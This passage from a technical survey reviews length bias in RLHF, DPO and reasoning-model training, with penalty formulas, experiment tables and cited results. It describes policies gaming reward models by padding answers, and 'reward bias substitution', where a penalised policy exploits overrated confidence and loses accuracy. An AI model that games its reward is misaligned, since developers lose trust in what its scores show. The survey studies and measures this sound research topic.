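Singhal and colleagues then trained Llama-7B policies against their reward models with PPO. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. To see how much of the reward gain came from length, they sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. On WebGPT the total gain was 0.82, but the gain within bins was 0.02, about 2% of the total. The gain within bins was 27% of the total on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers were close to the length limit from the start.

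They also replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on length:

1 − | |y|/L − 1 |

where |y| is the answer's length and L is a target, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. Together with the usual KL penalty, this reward did almost as well as a learned one. On WebGPT the resulting policy beat the starting model 56% of the time, against 58% for ordinary PPO. The figures were 64% and 63% on RLCD, and 59% and 58% on Stack.

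Length alone cannot explain these results, although the language models that judged the comparisons may have preferred longer answers. When Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight answers from the starting model, the answers averaged 141 tokens on WebGPT but won only 48% of the time. The policy trained for length with the KL penalty won more often, with an average of 118 tokens. When trained without the penalty, it averaged 167 tokens and won 53% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the policy had to reach the target length with more descriptive text.

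Their length penalty changes the reward to

r + (1 − |y|/N)σ

where N is a length that answers should not exceed and σ is a moving average of the standard deviation of rewards in each batch. Apart from a constant, this subtracts σ/N per token, so an answer of N tokens loses one standard deviation relative to an empty one. On WebGPT and Stack, training failed to converge, meaning that the reward did not rise. Variants such as a fixed deduction beyond a length threshold failed in similar ways. The table compares the penalty with two alternatives, a KL coefficient three times as large and a reward model trained on length-balanced data. Win rates are against standard PPO, and dashes mark missing results.

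| Method | WebGPT: tokens, wins | Stack: tokens, wins | RLCD: tokens, wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Standard PPO (KL coefficient 0.04) | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Length penalty | – | – | 72, 44% |
| KL coefficient 0.12 | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Length-balanced data | – | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |

On RLCD, the penalty removed more than half of the increase in length and about half of the improvement in win rate. The larger KL coefficient did no better in win rate there and did not shorten the answers, although it nearly halved their length on WebGPT. The best result came from correcting the reward model. On Stack, the policy trained with balanced data beat standard PPO and wrote shorter answers than the starting model. The models were small and the reward models weak by today's standards, so the failures to converge may not occur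 in current systems.

### The quality-length frontier

If one method gives better but longer answers than another, a single win rate cannot show which method is better. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained many policies with each method under different settings and plotted their scores against average length. The best score at each length forms the method's quality-length frontier. The method with the higher frontier is better, because comparing answers of equal length prevents judges' preference for longer answers from affecting the result.

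One study trained Vicuna-7B on OpenAssistant, a set of human-ranked conversations, using PPO and a simpler algorithm called ReMax. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers to 300 open-ended prompts with the starting model's answers. A stronger KL penalty limited the growth in length but brought the scores closer to the starting model's. Subtracting λ|y| from the reward, where |y| is the answer's length and λ is fixed, raised the best score achieved at a given length for both algorithms.

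Changing the reward model raised it further. The ODIN reward model has two output layers, or heads, on top of the same network. One produces a quality score r_Q and the other a length score r_L, and their sum has to predict the annotators' choices. Training also minimises

|ρ(r_Q, |y|)| − ρ(r_L, |y|)

where ρ is the correlation within a batch. This moves length information into r_L and out of r_Q. A further term makes the weights of the two heads orthogonal. During reinforcement learning, developers discard the length head and use only r_Q.

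The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out comparisons fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. In a study with 60 prompts for each comparison, eight college students preferred ODIN's policies to length-penalised policies whose answers were about as long. Chen and colleagues ran fewer experiments with the penalty because they had limited computing power, but they compared the two methods under the same training settings.

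The corrected reward model still treated long and short answers differently, even though its scores had almost no correlation with length. It agreed with annotators on 82% of the pairs where they had chosen the longer answer, but on only 45% of those where they had chosen the shorter one.

A fixed penalty has a further weakness, because the amount of correction it should make changes during training. The penalised reward has no correlation with length if

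Cov(r − λ|y|, |y|) = Cov(r, |y|) − λ Var(|y|) = 0

which gives λ = Cov(r, |y|)/Var(|y|). This is the slope of a straight line fitted to reward against length, using the answers that the policy currently generates. Suppose the slope is 0.002 at first and a developer sets λ to that value. If the policy then discovers a kind of closing summary that earns 0.01 per token, it still gains 0.008 for every token of padding. If later answers already contain everything the reward model gives credit for, the slope drops to zero, and the same penalty starts to remove useful detail.

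The factor σ in the formula by Singhal and colleagues solves only part of this problem. The required λ equals the correlation between reward and length, times the standard deviation of the reward, divided by the standard deviation of length. Their penalty adjusts only for the standard deviation of the reward. Chen and colleagues point out that the covariance can keep shifting, but they still use a constant that the developer tunes.

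### A length term inside DPO

DPO has no separate reward from which to subtract a penalty, so Park and colleagues derived a loss from the penalised objective

E[r(x,y) − λ|y|] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

Solving the formula for its optimum for the reward, as in ordinary DPO, gives

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + λ|y| + β log Z(x)

Z(x) cancels as before, and the loss for one pair is

−log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] + λ(|y_w| − |y_l|) )

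The penalty term λ has a plus sign because r is the reward behind the annotators' choices, including any preference for length. If the chosen answer is longer, the new term accounts for part of the choice, and the policy learns less from that pair. At the start of training, when the policy equals its reference, ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5 in the gradient. With λ = 0.01, the weight is 0.38 if the chosen answer is 50 tokens longer and 0.62 if it is 50 tokens shorter.

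Park and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data and on summaries of Reddit posts. Preferred answers in the dialogue data averaged 80 tokens and rejected ones 76, but the policies trained with ordinary DPO wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. Adding the length term brought the policies much closer to the starting model. Win rates judged by GPT-4 rose slightly on dialogue and fell slightly on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant.

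The benefit of the length term was clearer among policies with equally long answers. A strong KL penalty (β = 0.5) can also keep answers short, but policies with a weaker KL penalty and a length term had win rates almost 20% higher on dialogue and almost 15% higher on summaries at the same average length. They also moved further from the reference. Ordinary DPO's dialogue results peaked within the first tenth of an epoch, when its answers were already nearly twice as long as the starting model's. With the length term, the win rate kept improving over two epochs and ended higher than ordinary DPO's, with about half the length and less than 40% of the KL divergence.

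Park and colleagues traced the excess length to answers outside the training data. Length explained 30–46% of the variance in the implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), on answers that the trained policies generated. The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the dataset's own answers, so a developer who checked only the preference data would have missed the bias.

However, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the length term does not reduce over-optimisation and might make it worse. They trained Pythia models of the same size on Reddit summaries, with and without the term, at a range of KL distances. The term changed the relationship between KL and win rate, but the win rate eventually fell as KL grew in both cases. At small distances, the policy with the length term did worse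 than ordinary DPO, although it did better after a correction for length.

This is consistent with the steady improvement that Park and colleagues saw at one setting of β on the dialogue data. A length term removes one source of undeserved reward, but the policy can still exploit others. Rafailov and colleagues also found that length explained more of the implicit reward in smaller models and at smaller KL distances. They hypothesise that a policy relies more on simple features such as length when it has limited capacity or can't move far from the reference model. If so, a strong KL penalty may keep answers short while length still accounts for a larger share of what the policy learns.

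### When the judge also prefers long answers

Most of these experiments used win rates judged by GPT-4, which also favours longer answers. The penalty may therefore be better for quality than the win rates suggest. But some of GPT-4's preference may be justified, because longer answers are often more thorough. According to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), the developers of AdapAlpaca, a benchmark that compares answers of matched length, argue that long answers win mainly because they contain more information.

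Comparisons with human choices suggest that some judging models, but not all, overvalue length. Saito, Wachi and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, found that language models favoured longer answers in creative writing and agreed less with people when people had preferred the shorter answer. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judging models on answers with added filler. Three preferred the padded versions, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude preferred the originals. When the longer answer was complete and the shorter one was cut off, all five chose the longer one at least 88% of the time. A judge can therefore favour complete answers without favouring padded ones, but developers need to test the judge they use.

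Length-controlled evaluation tries to estimate what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, developed it for AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions on which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. They fit the judge's preferences with the formula

P(model wins) = σ( θ + φ tanh(Δ/s) + ψγ_x )

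where Δ is the difference in length between the two answers and s is the standard deviation of such differences. The coefficient θ measures the model's general advantage over the baseline, and φ measures the effect of length. The number γ_x describes how difficult instruction x is for the baseline, and ψ adjusts the model's advantage accordingly. The tanh function levels off, so very large differences in length count for little more than large ones. To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues drop the φ term and average the remaining predictions over all instructions.

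They tested this by asking models to be concise or as detailed as possible. The baseline model's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% with the concise prompt and 64.3% with the detailed one. After length control, the range narrowed to 41.9–51.6%. Across 38 models, the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This suggests that the uncorrected judge's scores were more biased towards long answers than users' votes were, although the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

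The method has limits too. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that users' votes probably have their own biases. The formula also uses one length coefficient for all of a model's answers, although length may help on some prompts and hurt on others. If a model's longer answers win because they are more complete, the length term may remove part of that advantage from the score. A length-controlled score is still a better test of a length penalty than a raw win rate, because it is much harder to raise by padding.

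### Bias that varies with length and prompt

The undeserved reward for an extra token may depend on how long the answer already is. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a small model to predict reward from length. The fitted curve rose steeply and almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes sloped slightly downwards.

The paper compares its curved correction with a linear penalty and ODIN. The researchers used each reward model to label the better answer in 8,000 pairs, then trained policies on those labels with DPO. The table shows average token counts and length-controlled win rates against the starting model.

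| Reward model | Qwen2.5-7B: wins, tokens | Gemma2-9B: wins, tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.6%, 254 | 57.4%, 267 |
| Linear length penalty | 57.7%, 227 | 57.8%, 250 |
| ODIN | 58.9%, 244 | 58.0%, 214 |
| Curved correction | 62.2%, 174 | 59.5%, 189 |

The linear penalty shortened the answers by about a tenth and hardly changed their quality. The curved correction shortened them by about 30% and improved the win rate on both models, though by only two points on Gemma. The tests did not include PPO, where the policy keeps producing new answers and could move beyond the lengths used to fit the curve.

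Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, let the correction depend on the prompt. A request to explain something as if to a five-year-old calls for a longer answer than a question about what makes garlic spicy. Their reward model has a quality head and a length head like ODIN's, but it keeps both and computes

r_Q(x,y) + g(x) r_L(x,y)

where a third head predicts from the prompt how much length should matter.

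Bu and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B on WebGPT with PPO and had GPT-4o compare each policy with one trained on an uncorrected reward model. The policy with the prompt-dependent correction won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%. The ODIN policy won 28% and lost 31%. Average length was 261 tokens without correction, 228 with the prompt-dependent correction and 206 with ODIN. Bu and colleagues conclude that ODIN overcorrects on prompts where people want detail. On those prompts, the ODIN policy won 26% of comparisons and lost 40%, compared with 30% won and 22% lost on the other prompts.

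Their evidence on the reward models themselves is weaker. They split the test pairs by whether the chosen answer was longer or shorter than the rejected one, and ODIN's error rate rose from 19% to 45% on pairs where the chosen answer was longer. But a reward model that only counted words would make no errors on those pairs, so a successful correction should lose some accuracy on them.

Differences between prompts can also make a correction look better than it is. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) re-tested a published method that fits a smooth curve to reward against length and subtracts it. Across all prompts, the average size of the correlation between reward and length in five reward models fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, four of the five models now scored longer answers lower, and in three of them this correlation was stronger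 than the original one. Reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling both compare answers to the same prompt, so the within-prompt correlation matters more for training.

### Effects on other qualities

A length penalty can shorten answers but also make them worse in ways that average length does not reveal. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against a recent 8-billion-parameter reward model, subtracting 0, 0.04 or 0.08 from the reward per token. They ran each setting with four random seeds, then tested the policies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and TriviaQA, where models must supply their own answers. For TriviaQA they also asked how confident the model was in each answer.

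| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 0.04 | λ = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

At λ = 0.08, answers were 17% shorter than without the penalty, but TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points and stated confidence rose by four. Confidence also became a worse guide to whether an answer was correct. Training without a length penalty caused none of these changes, so the penalty was responsible. MMLU accuracy did not fall, so a developer who relied on it would have missed the problem.

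Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, because the policy makes up for the lost length bonus by exploiting another feature that the reward model overrates. Hedges make answers longer, so a length penalty discourages them. Other research has found that reward models tend to score confident answers higher. The explanation is plausible, but Lamparth and colleagues did not test directly whether confidence earned the policy more reward, and a small rise in confidence does not explain why so many more answers were wrong. The study covers only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. The TriviaQA result at λ = 0.08 varied a lot between seeds, with a 95% confidence interval from 29% to 52%.

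A simplified model in the paper shows when such side effects are likely. Suppose that length, confidence and quality have a joint normal distribution under the reference policy, and that the proxy reward is their sum. At the KL-penalised optimum, each feature's average has moved by its covariance with the reward, divided by β. Removing length from the reward therefore changes the averages by

- quality: −Cov(length, quality)/β
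- confidence: −Cov(length, confidence)/β

If the reference policy's longer answers tend to be better, removing the length bonus lowers average quality, even though length itself has no value. If its longer answers tend to be less confident, removing the bonus raises confidence. Both effects depend on the reference policy, so the same correction to the same reward model can help one policy and harm another. Lamparth and colleagues use this model to prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the true quality of every answer in the set is known.

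A length penalty might also encourage sycophancy. The researchers examined 14,375 answers that eight language models gave to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty could favour them. In the GRPO experiment, however, the penalty did not significantly change how often the policy abandoned an answer when a user objected.

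To detect such effects, Lamparth and colleagues recommend training a policy, or at least running best-of-n sampling, with and without the correction, then comparing the outputs' true quality, length, confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 bias-correction studies they surveyed reported all the evidence needed to rule out a harmful substitution.

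## Penalties on reasoning length and complexity

A length penalty reduces the reward by the same amount for every token, whether the text is a dense proof or one sentence repeated twenty times. A complexity penalty could treat these differently, but "complexity" has several meanings, and developers have rarely penalised any of them except length. Most of the evidence on these penalties comes from reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before their final answer.

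### What complexity can mean

Token count is the simplest measure, and it tracks the compute needed to generate an answer. Compressibility is another measure. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it, so the word "yes" repeated a thousand times is long but not complex. No algorithm can compute it exactly, but compression programs can estimate it. *Computing Complexity-aware Plans Using Kolmogorov Complexity* (2021) penalises the complexity of action sequences in planning problems. In a language model, the same penalty would discourage gibberish but not repetition.

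A third meaning of complexity is difficulty of reading, which a length penalty can increase. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) reports GRPO experiments in which the policy could choose between a shorter and a longer grammatical variant, such as "I know she left" and "I know that she left". People choose between such variants by context. With any length penalty and no KL penalty, the policies left out "that" more than 98% of the time and still succeeded at the task. The paper speculates that checkable rewards let models drift towards language that people find harder to follow.

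Complexity can also mean how much the output depends on the prompt. Mutual information measures this:

I(X;Y) = E[log π(y|x) − log π̄(y)]

where π̄(y) is the policy's average distribution over answers across all prompts. A policy that ignores the prompt has zero mutual information. Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, subtracted a multiple of this quantity from the reward of agents in two small grid worlds, where the agent's position plays the part of the prompt. Stronger penalties gave simpler policies that earned less. When the map changed, these policies lost less at first but also ended up with lower rewards. The equivalent for a language model would be more generic answers.

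### The KL penalty as a complexity cost

Mutual information is closely related to the KL divergence. Let m(y) be any fixed distribution over answers that does not depend on the prompt. The log-ratio between the policy and m splits into two parts:

log[π(y|x)/m(y)] = log[π(y|x)/π̄(y)] + log[π̄(y)/m(y)]

Averaging over prompts and the policy's answers gives

E_x KL(π(·|x)‖m) = I(X;Y) + KL(π̄‖m)

The last term is never negative, so the average KL divergence from m is at least the mutual information. *Fixing a Broken ELBO* (2017) derives this bound for models that compress data, and *Comparing Comparators in Generalization Bounds* (2023) calls it the "golden formula".

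Suppose there are two equally common prompts, and the policy always answers the first with A and the second with B. The mutual information between prompt and answer is log 2, or 0.69. If m gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1, the average KL is 1.20, which is the mutual information plus 0.51 because the policy uses B more often than m does. A policy that always answered A would have an average KL of only 0.11. A KL penalty towards a fixed m is therefore a penalty on complexity plus a penalty on unusual answers.

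In RLHF, the reference policy does depend on the prompt, which changes the formula to

E_x KL(π‖π_ref) = I(X;Y) + KL(π̄‖m) − E[log(π_ref(y|x)/m(y))]

for any m that covers the same answers. The subtracted term is a credit for answers that the reference policy already ties to their prompts. A policy identical to the reference pays nothing, however complex its answers are. The ordinary KL penalty therefore limits added complexity and does not make the policy simpler than its starting point.

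### Complexity penalties other than length

Hardly any experiments in RLHF with a reward learned from human preferences explicitly penalise a form of complexity other than length. The closest examples come from training on problems with checkable answers.

*Reasoning as Compression* (2026) penalises each token by its surprisal, −log Q(token), where Q(token) is the probability that a second language model, Q, gives it. A token with probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the penalty, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. The total is the length of the text after ideal compression with Q, so this is a practical version of a compressibility penalty. If Q gives all V tokens in the vocabulary equal probability, every token adds log V and the penalty reduces to plain length. The paper reports a better trade-off between accuracy and length than simple length penalties achieve. The result depends on a good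 Q, because a weak model's predictions are closer to uniform, which makes the penalty closer to plain length.

The average surprisal under Q equals the policy's KL divergence from Q plus the policy's entropy, so penalising it discourages variety as well as unusual text.

Other methods target particular kinds of waste. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) penalises words that signal reflection, by an amount that depends on the problem's complexity, but keeps a length penalty for other verbosity. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) trains a separate model to score conciseness, because length penalties can shrink answers to almost nothing or make training collapse. *Know When to Stop* (2026) targets chains of thought that drift from one answer to another, arguing that penalties on token counts also penalise legitimate complex reasoning.

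### Why reasoning gets long

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out that when a program checks only the final answer, a correct solution earns the same reward with 50 tokens as with 2,000. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that as GRPO training made Qwen3-4B-Base more accurate, the model also did more checking after the correct answer had appeared. GRPO gives every token in a chain of thought the same advantage, so a correct answer also reinforces the redundant text that follows it.

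*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that longer chains of thought were wrong more often on six mathematics benchmarks, especially in models trained with reinforcement learning. But models tend to write more on problems that are hard for them, so the correlation does not show that a shorter chain would have been right.

### Four length penalties

Developers can subtract the usual length penalty, λ|y|, from a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Four widely used alternatives differ in what they compare the length with and whether they penalise wrong answers.

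Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, the report on a reasoning model from the company Moonshot AI, compare each answer with others to the same prompt. They add λ times

0.5 − (|y| − ℓ_min)/(ℓ_max − ℓ_min)

where ℓ_min and ℓ_max are the shortest and longest lengths in the group. For wrong answers, they replace any positive value with zero. In a group with lengths of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, correct answers would get +0.5, 0 and −0.5 before multiplication by λ, and wrong answers 0, 0 and −0.5. Only relative position counts, so lengths of 1,000, 1,005 and 1,010 tokens would give the same values. The penalty slowed early training, so Du and colleagues first trained without it and switched it on later.

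If every answer in a group is wrong, this formula still favours the shorter ones, although the problem may need more reasoning. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) argues that rewarding brevity in wrong answers may encourage reward hacking.

*DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, penalises only answers near the maximum length:

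- 0 if |y| ≤ L − C
- (L − C − |y|)/C if L − C < |y| ≤ L
- −1 if |y| > L

With L = 20,480 and C = 4,096, the penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and reaches −0.5 at 18,432. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so even a correct answer of 20,480 tokens scores higher than a short wrong one. The penalty is meant more to avoid a sudden loss of reward when the system cuts off sound but long reasoning than to save tokens. Adding it raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, from 38% to 41%. The system uses no KL penalty because long reasoning is expected to take the policy far from its starting point.

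Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, let the user choose the length. They add an instruction such as "Think for 2,000 tokens" to each prompt and train with

1[correct] − λ| n − |y| |

where n is the requested length and 1[correct] is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. At their λ of 0.0003, missing the target by 1,000 tokens in either direction costs 0.3. A second version, L1-Max, treats n as an upper limit:

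1[correct] × clip(λ(n − |y|) + 0.5, 0, 1)

The clip function keeps the value between 0 and 1. A correct answer exactly at the limit earns 0.5, shorter correct answers earn more, and wrong answers always earn 0.

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, also penalise only correct answers. Their reward is

1[correct] × (1 − λσ((|y| − μ_c)/s_c))

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model, and μ_c and s_c are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of correct answers to that prompt. At λ = 0.2, a correct answer of average length earns 0.90, and one that is a standard deviation longer earns 0.85. No correct answer earns less than 0.8, so a wrong answer can never score higher by being short.

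They prove that the optimal policy under this reward is still always correct if it can set the probability of each answer separately and can produce a correct answer to every prompt. A real policy can only learn methods that succeed more or less often, so a penalty on correct answers alone can still reduce accuracy. Suppose careful reasoning is right 95% of the time and one standard deviation longer than average, while quick reasoning is right 90% of the time and one standard deviation shorter. At λ = 0.2, their expected rewards are 0.81 and 0.85, so training favours quick reasoning. At λ = 0.05, they are 0.92 and 0.89, so training favours careful reasoning.

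### Easy and hard problems

Arora and Zanette trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for 100 steps. At λ = 0.1, its average response length on the MATH benchmark fell from about 4,000 to 2,800 tokens, while accuracy fell by 1%. At λ = 0.2, its average length on AIME fell from about 14,000 to 9,000 tokens, while accuracy fell by 2%. Compared with training at λ = 0, a λ of 0.2 cut token use by 77% on GSM8K's school-level problems but only 22% on AIME. The largest value, 0.4, shortened answers quickly but reduced accuracy more. Arora and Zanette kept a KL penalty, but with a β of only 0.001 it would barely restrain the optimal policy.

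A fixed limit is less flexible. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained models for 800 steps with several methods. Where the table lists a limit, correct answers longer than that limit lose their reward. The last two rows use Arora and Zanette's penalty.

| Training | AIME 2024: score, tokens | MATH-500: score, tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No length penalty | 41.0%, 12,885 | 87.2%, 5,788 |
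| Limit of 8,000 tokens | 34.8%, 6,684 | 87.6%, 2,918 |
| Limit of 4,000 tokens | 32.5%, 3,419 | 86.5%, 1,438 |
| Correct answers only, λ = 0.01 | 41.4%, 9,544 | 76.0%, 1,349 |
| Correct answers only, λ = 0.2 | 41.3%, 10,412 | 60.5%, 1,265 |

The 4,000-token limit cut token use by about three-quarters on both benchmarks. It lowered accuracy by 8.5 points on AIME but by less than one point on the easier MATH-500. The penalty on correct answers preserved accuracy on AIME but reduced it on MATH-500.

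One likely reason is that all the answers to an easy prompt are often correct, so only length separates them. Arora and Zanette warned that dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation can then cancel λ, and they omitted that division. If Li and colleagues kept it, as GRPO normally does, that would explain why a λ of 0.01 shortened MATH-500 answers almost as much as 0.2. Li and colleagues also trained for eight times as many steps. The Kimi penalty did even worse in their experiments, where training collapsed. They attribute the collapse to the penalty's additive form.

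Difficulty also depends on the model. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) sorted questions by how often models could already solve them, then compared longer and shorter answers to the same question. Length made little difference to accuracy on questions the models usually got right or usually got wrong. On questions they solved only some of the time, accuracy was highest when the reasoning was about as long as the average correct answer or slightly shorter. These comparisons involve no training, but they suggest why a limit can do so much harm on AIME, where models of this size solve only some of the problems.

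As training goes on, there is also less room to shorten answers without losing accuracy. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) found that shorter answers were more often correct at first, but that this link weakened during training. Among penalty weights (λ) of 0.5, 1 and 2, larger values cut length faster but lost more accuracy for the same reduction in length.

### Too little and too much reasoning

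*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) is the most systematic comparison of length penalties. It covers three models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, each trained with different penalties and strengths but an otherwise identical setup. In many cases accuracy rose with average length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. With a penalty, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 using about 6,600 tokens per answer, compared with 19.5% using more than 12,000 without one. Two programming benchmarks also showed a peak.

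For Qwen3-1.7B, training without a penalty matched or slightly beat the best penalised policy. The 24.7% figure also comes from whichever of several settings scored best on the test itself, so a developer who had to choose λ in advance might gain less.

To find out why long reasoning fails, Nohara and colleagues sampled many answers to each problem and grouped identical ones. Mode accuracy is the share of problems on which the most common answer is correct. Mode leakage is the average share of samples that give some other answer.

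Policies with very short reasoning had low mode accuracy, meaning their most common answer was correct on few problems, and in most settings their samples did not converge on any one answer. With longer reasoning, the most common answer was correct on more problems, but at the longest lengths individual samples differed from it more often.

These two trends can coexist. Suppose four of ten samples are correct and the other six share one wrong answer. If those six instead gave six different wrong answers, the correct answer would be the most common, but a single sample would still be right only 40% of the time. The best reasoning length therefore depends on whether people take a single answer or a majority vote over many samples, and it can be longer for a majority vote.

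### When a simple penalty works

*Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) warns that with the plain penalty λ|y|, a large λ can lead to very short, wrong answers, while a small λ may hardly shorten answers at all. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) gives an example of the first problem. With λ = 0.005 and a KL penalty of β = 0.04, Llama-3.2-1B's answers on GSM8K shrank from 78 to 29 tokens in 50 steps, and accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. Yet the average penalised reward rose from 0.15 to 0.21, because cutting 49 tokens raised it by more than the drop in accuracy lowered it. The original answers were already short, so there was little to remove except useful steps.

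In *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2025), a similar penalty worked well. The task, Flawed Fictions, asks whether a short story contains a plot hole. Qwen2.5-7B answered 57% of the questions correctly before training, using 400 tokens on average. Ordinary GRPO training raised accuracy to 88.7% and cut the length to 115 tokens. Adding

−0.5 × |y|/(maximum length)

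and giving no reward to truncated answers raised accuracy to 91.9% with only 17 tokens.

The three-point gain in accuracy is small, amounting to about two stories in a test set of about 62. The reduction in reasoning length is much clearer, as the trained model apparently needed almost no written reasoning to reach its yes-or-no answer. It may partly have learned to recognise traces of the language model that inserted the plot holes, since the much stronger o3-mini scored only 63% without such training. Gurung and colleagues expect the penalty to be harder to balance in long-form writing, where the length of the text is part of the task.

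### Length budgets in released models

Some developers have used these penalties in released models. After the main training of Kimi k1.5, Du and colleagues ran a separate phase with the length penalty and a lower maximum length to produce a short-reasoning version. It scored 60.8% on AIME and 94.6% on MATH-500, compared with 77.5% and 96.2% for the long-reasoning version. Accuracy again fell much more on the harder benchmark, AIME, although the penalty was not the only difference between the two versions.

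The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a Korean model trained with both L1 penalties. Its developers added "Think for maximum N tokens" to each prompt, with N between 1,024 and 16,384. They used the exact-length penalty for about 300 steps to teach the model to follow a budget, then the upper-limit penalty for about 100 steps to shorten its reasoning where possible.

The original L1 experiments, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, provide the best measurements of how much such budgets reduce accuracy. The model's answers missed the requested length by about 3% on mathematics, but by 20–40% on other subjects. The exact-length version scored about 1% lower than the same model trained without length instructions, mostly because of AIME. L1-Max closed that gap, since it could use fewer tokens on easy problems. Both comparisons used models trained with a limit of 4,000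 tokens, so they do not measure the loss relative to much longer reasoning.

For larger models, *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports that its method shortened answers by 28% for Qwen3-8B and 40% for Qwen3-32B, while lowering accuracy by up to 2.5 percentage points. The method combined fine-tuning on selected answers with a length penalty that adapts during reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems.

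## Ways of combining a length term with the reward

Developers can subtract a length penalty from the reward, apply the penalty only to successful answers, multiply the reward by a length factor, or leave the reward unchanged and adjust the advantage. The choice matters most in group-relative training, because a length term that changes one answer's score also changes the advantages of the other answers in its group.

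Let R be the reward, S a score that is higher for shorter answers, and A(·) the calculation that turns a group's scores into advantages. The four forms are:

- additive: A(R + λS)
- gated: A(R + λS × 1[success])
- multiplicative: A(R × S)
- advantage-level: A(R) + λh, where h is a bonus for short answers

### How a length term reverses an advantage

Suppose a reward model gives similar scores to four answers to the same prompt, and the best answer is also the longest. The last three columns of the table show each answer's score minus the group's average. The multiplicative version multiplies the reward by 1/(1 + 0.1 × length/average length).

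| Reward | Tokens | No length term | Subtract 0.0005 per token | Multiply by length factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 400 | +0.030 | −0.045 | −0.011 |
| 0.78 | 200 | +0.010 | +0.035 | +0.022 |
| 0.76 | 300 | −0.010 | −0.035 | −0.022 |
| 0.74 | 100 | −0.030 | +0.045 | +0.011 |

Subtracting the length term lowers the best answer's score by 0.20 points and the group's average by 0.125, so the best answer falls below average. The worst answer loses only 0.05 and has the highest advantage. Training would therefore make the best answer less likely and the worst one more likely. Multiplication changes the scores less but also reverses the signs of these two answers' advantages. Dividing by the group's standard deviation would change the size of the advantages but not their signs.

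Whether a reversal does harm depends on the purpose of the penalty. If the reward model wrongly adds 0.0005 per token, the true qualities are 0.60, 0.68, 0.61 and 0.69, and subtracting the penalty gives the correct advantages. If the rewards are accurate and the developer only wants to save tokens, the same subtraction trains the policy to avoid its best answer.

### Groups where only length differs

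The standard deviation causes a separate problem when every answer in a group fails. All the answers then have the same R, and with an additive penalty the advantage becomes

(λS − λμ_S)/(λσ_S) = (S − μ_S)/σ_S

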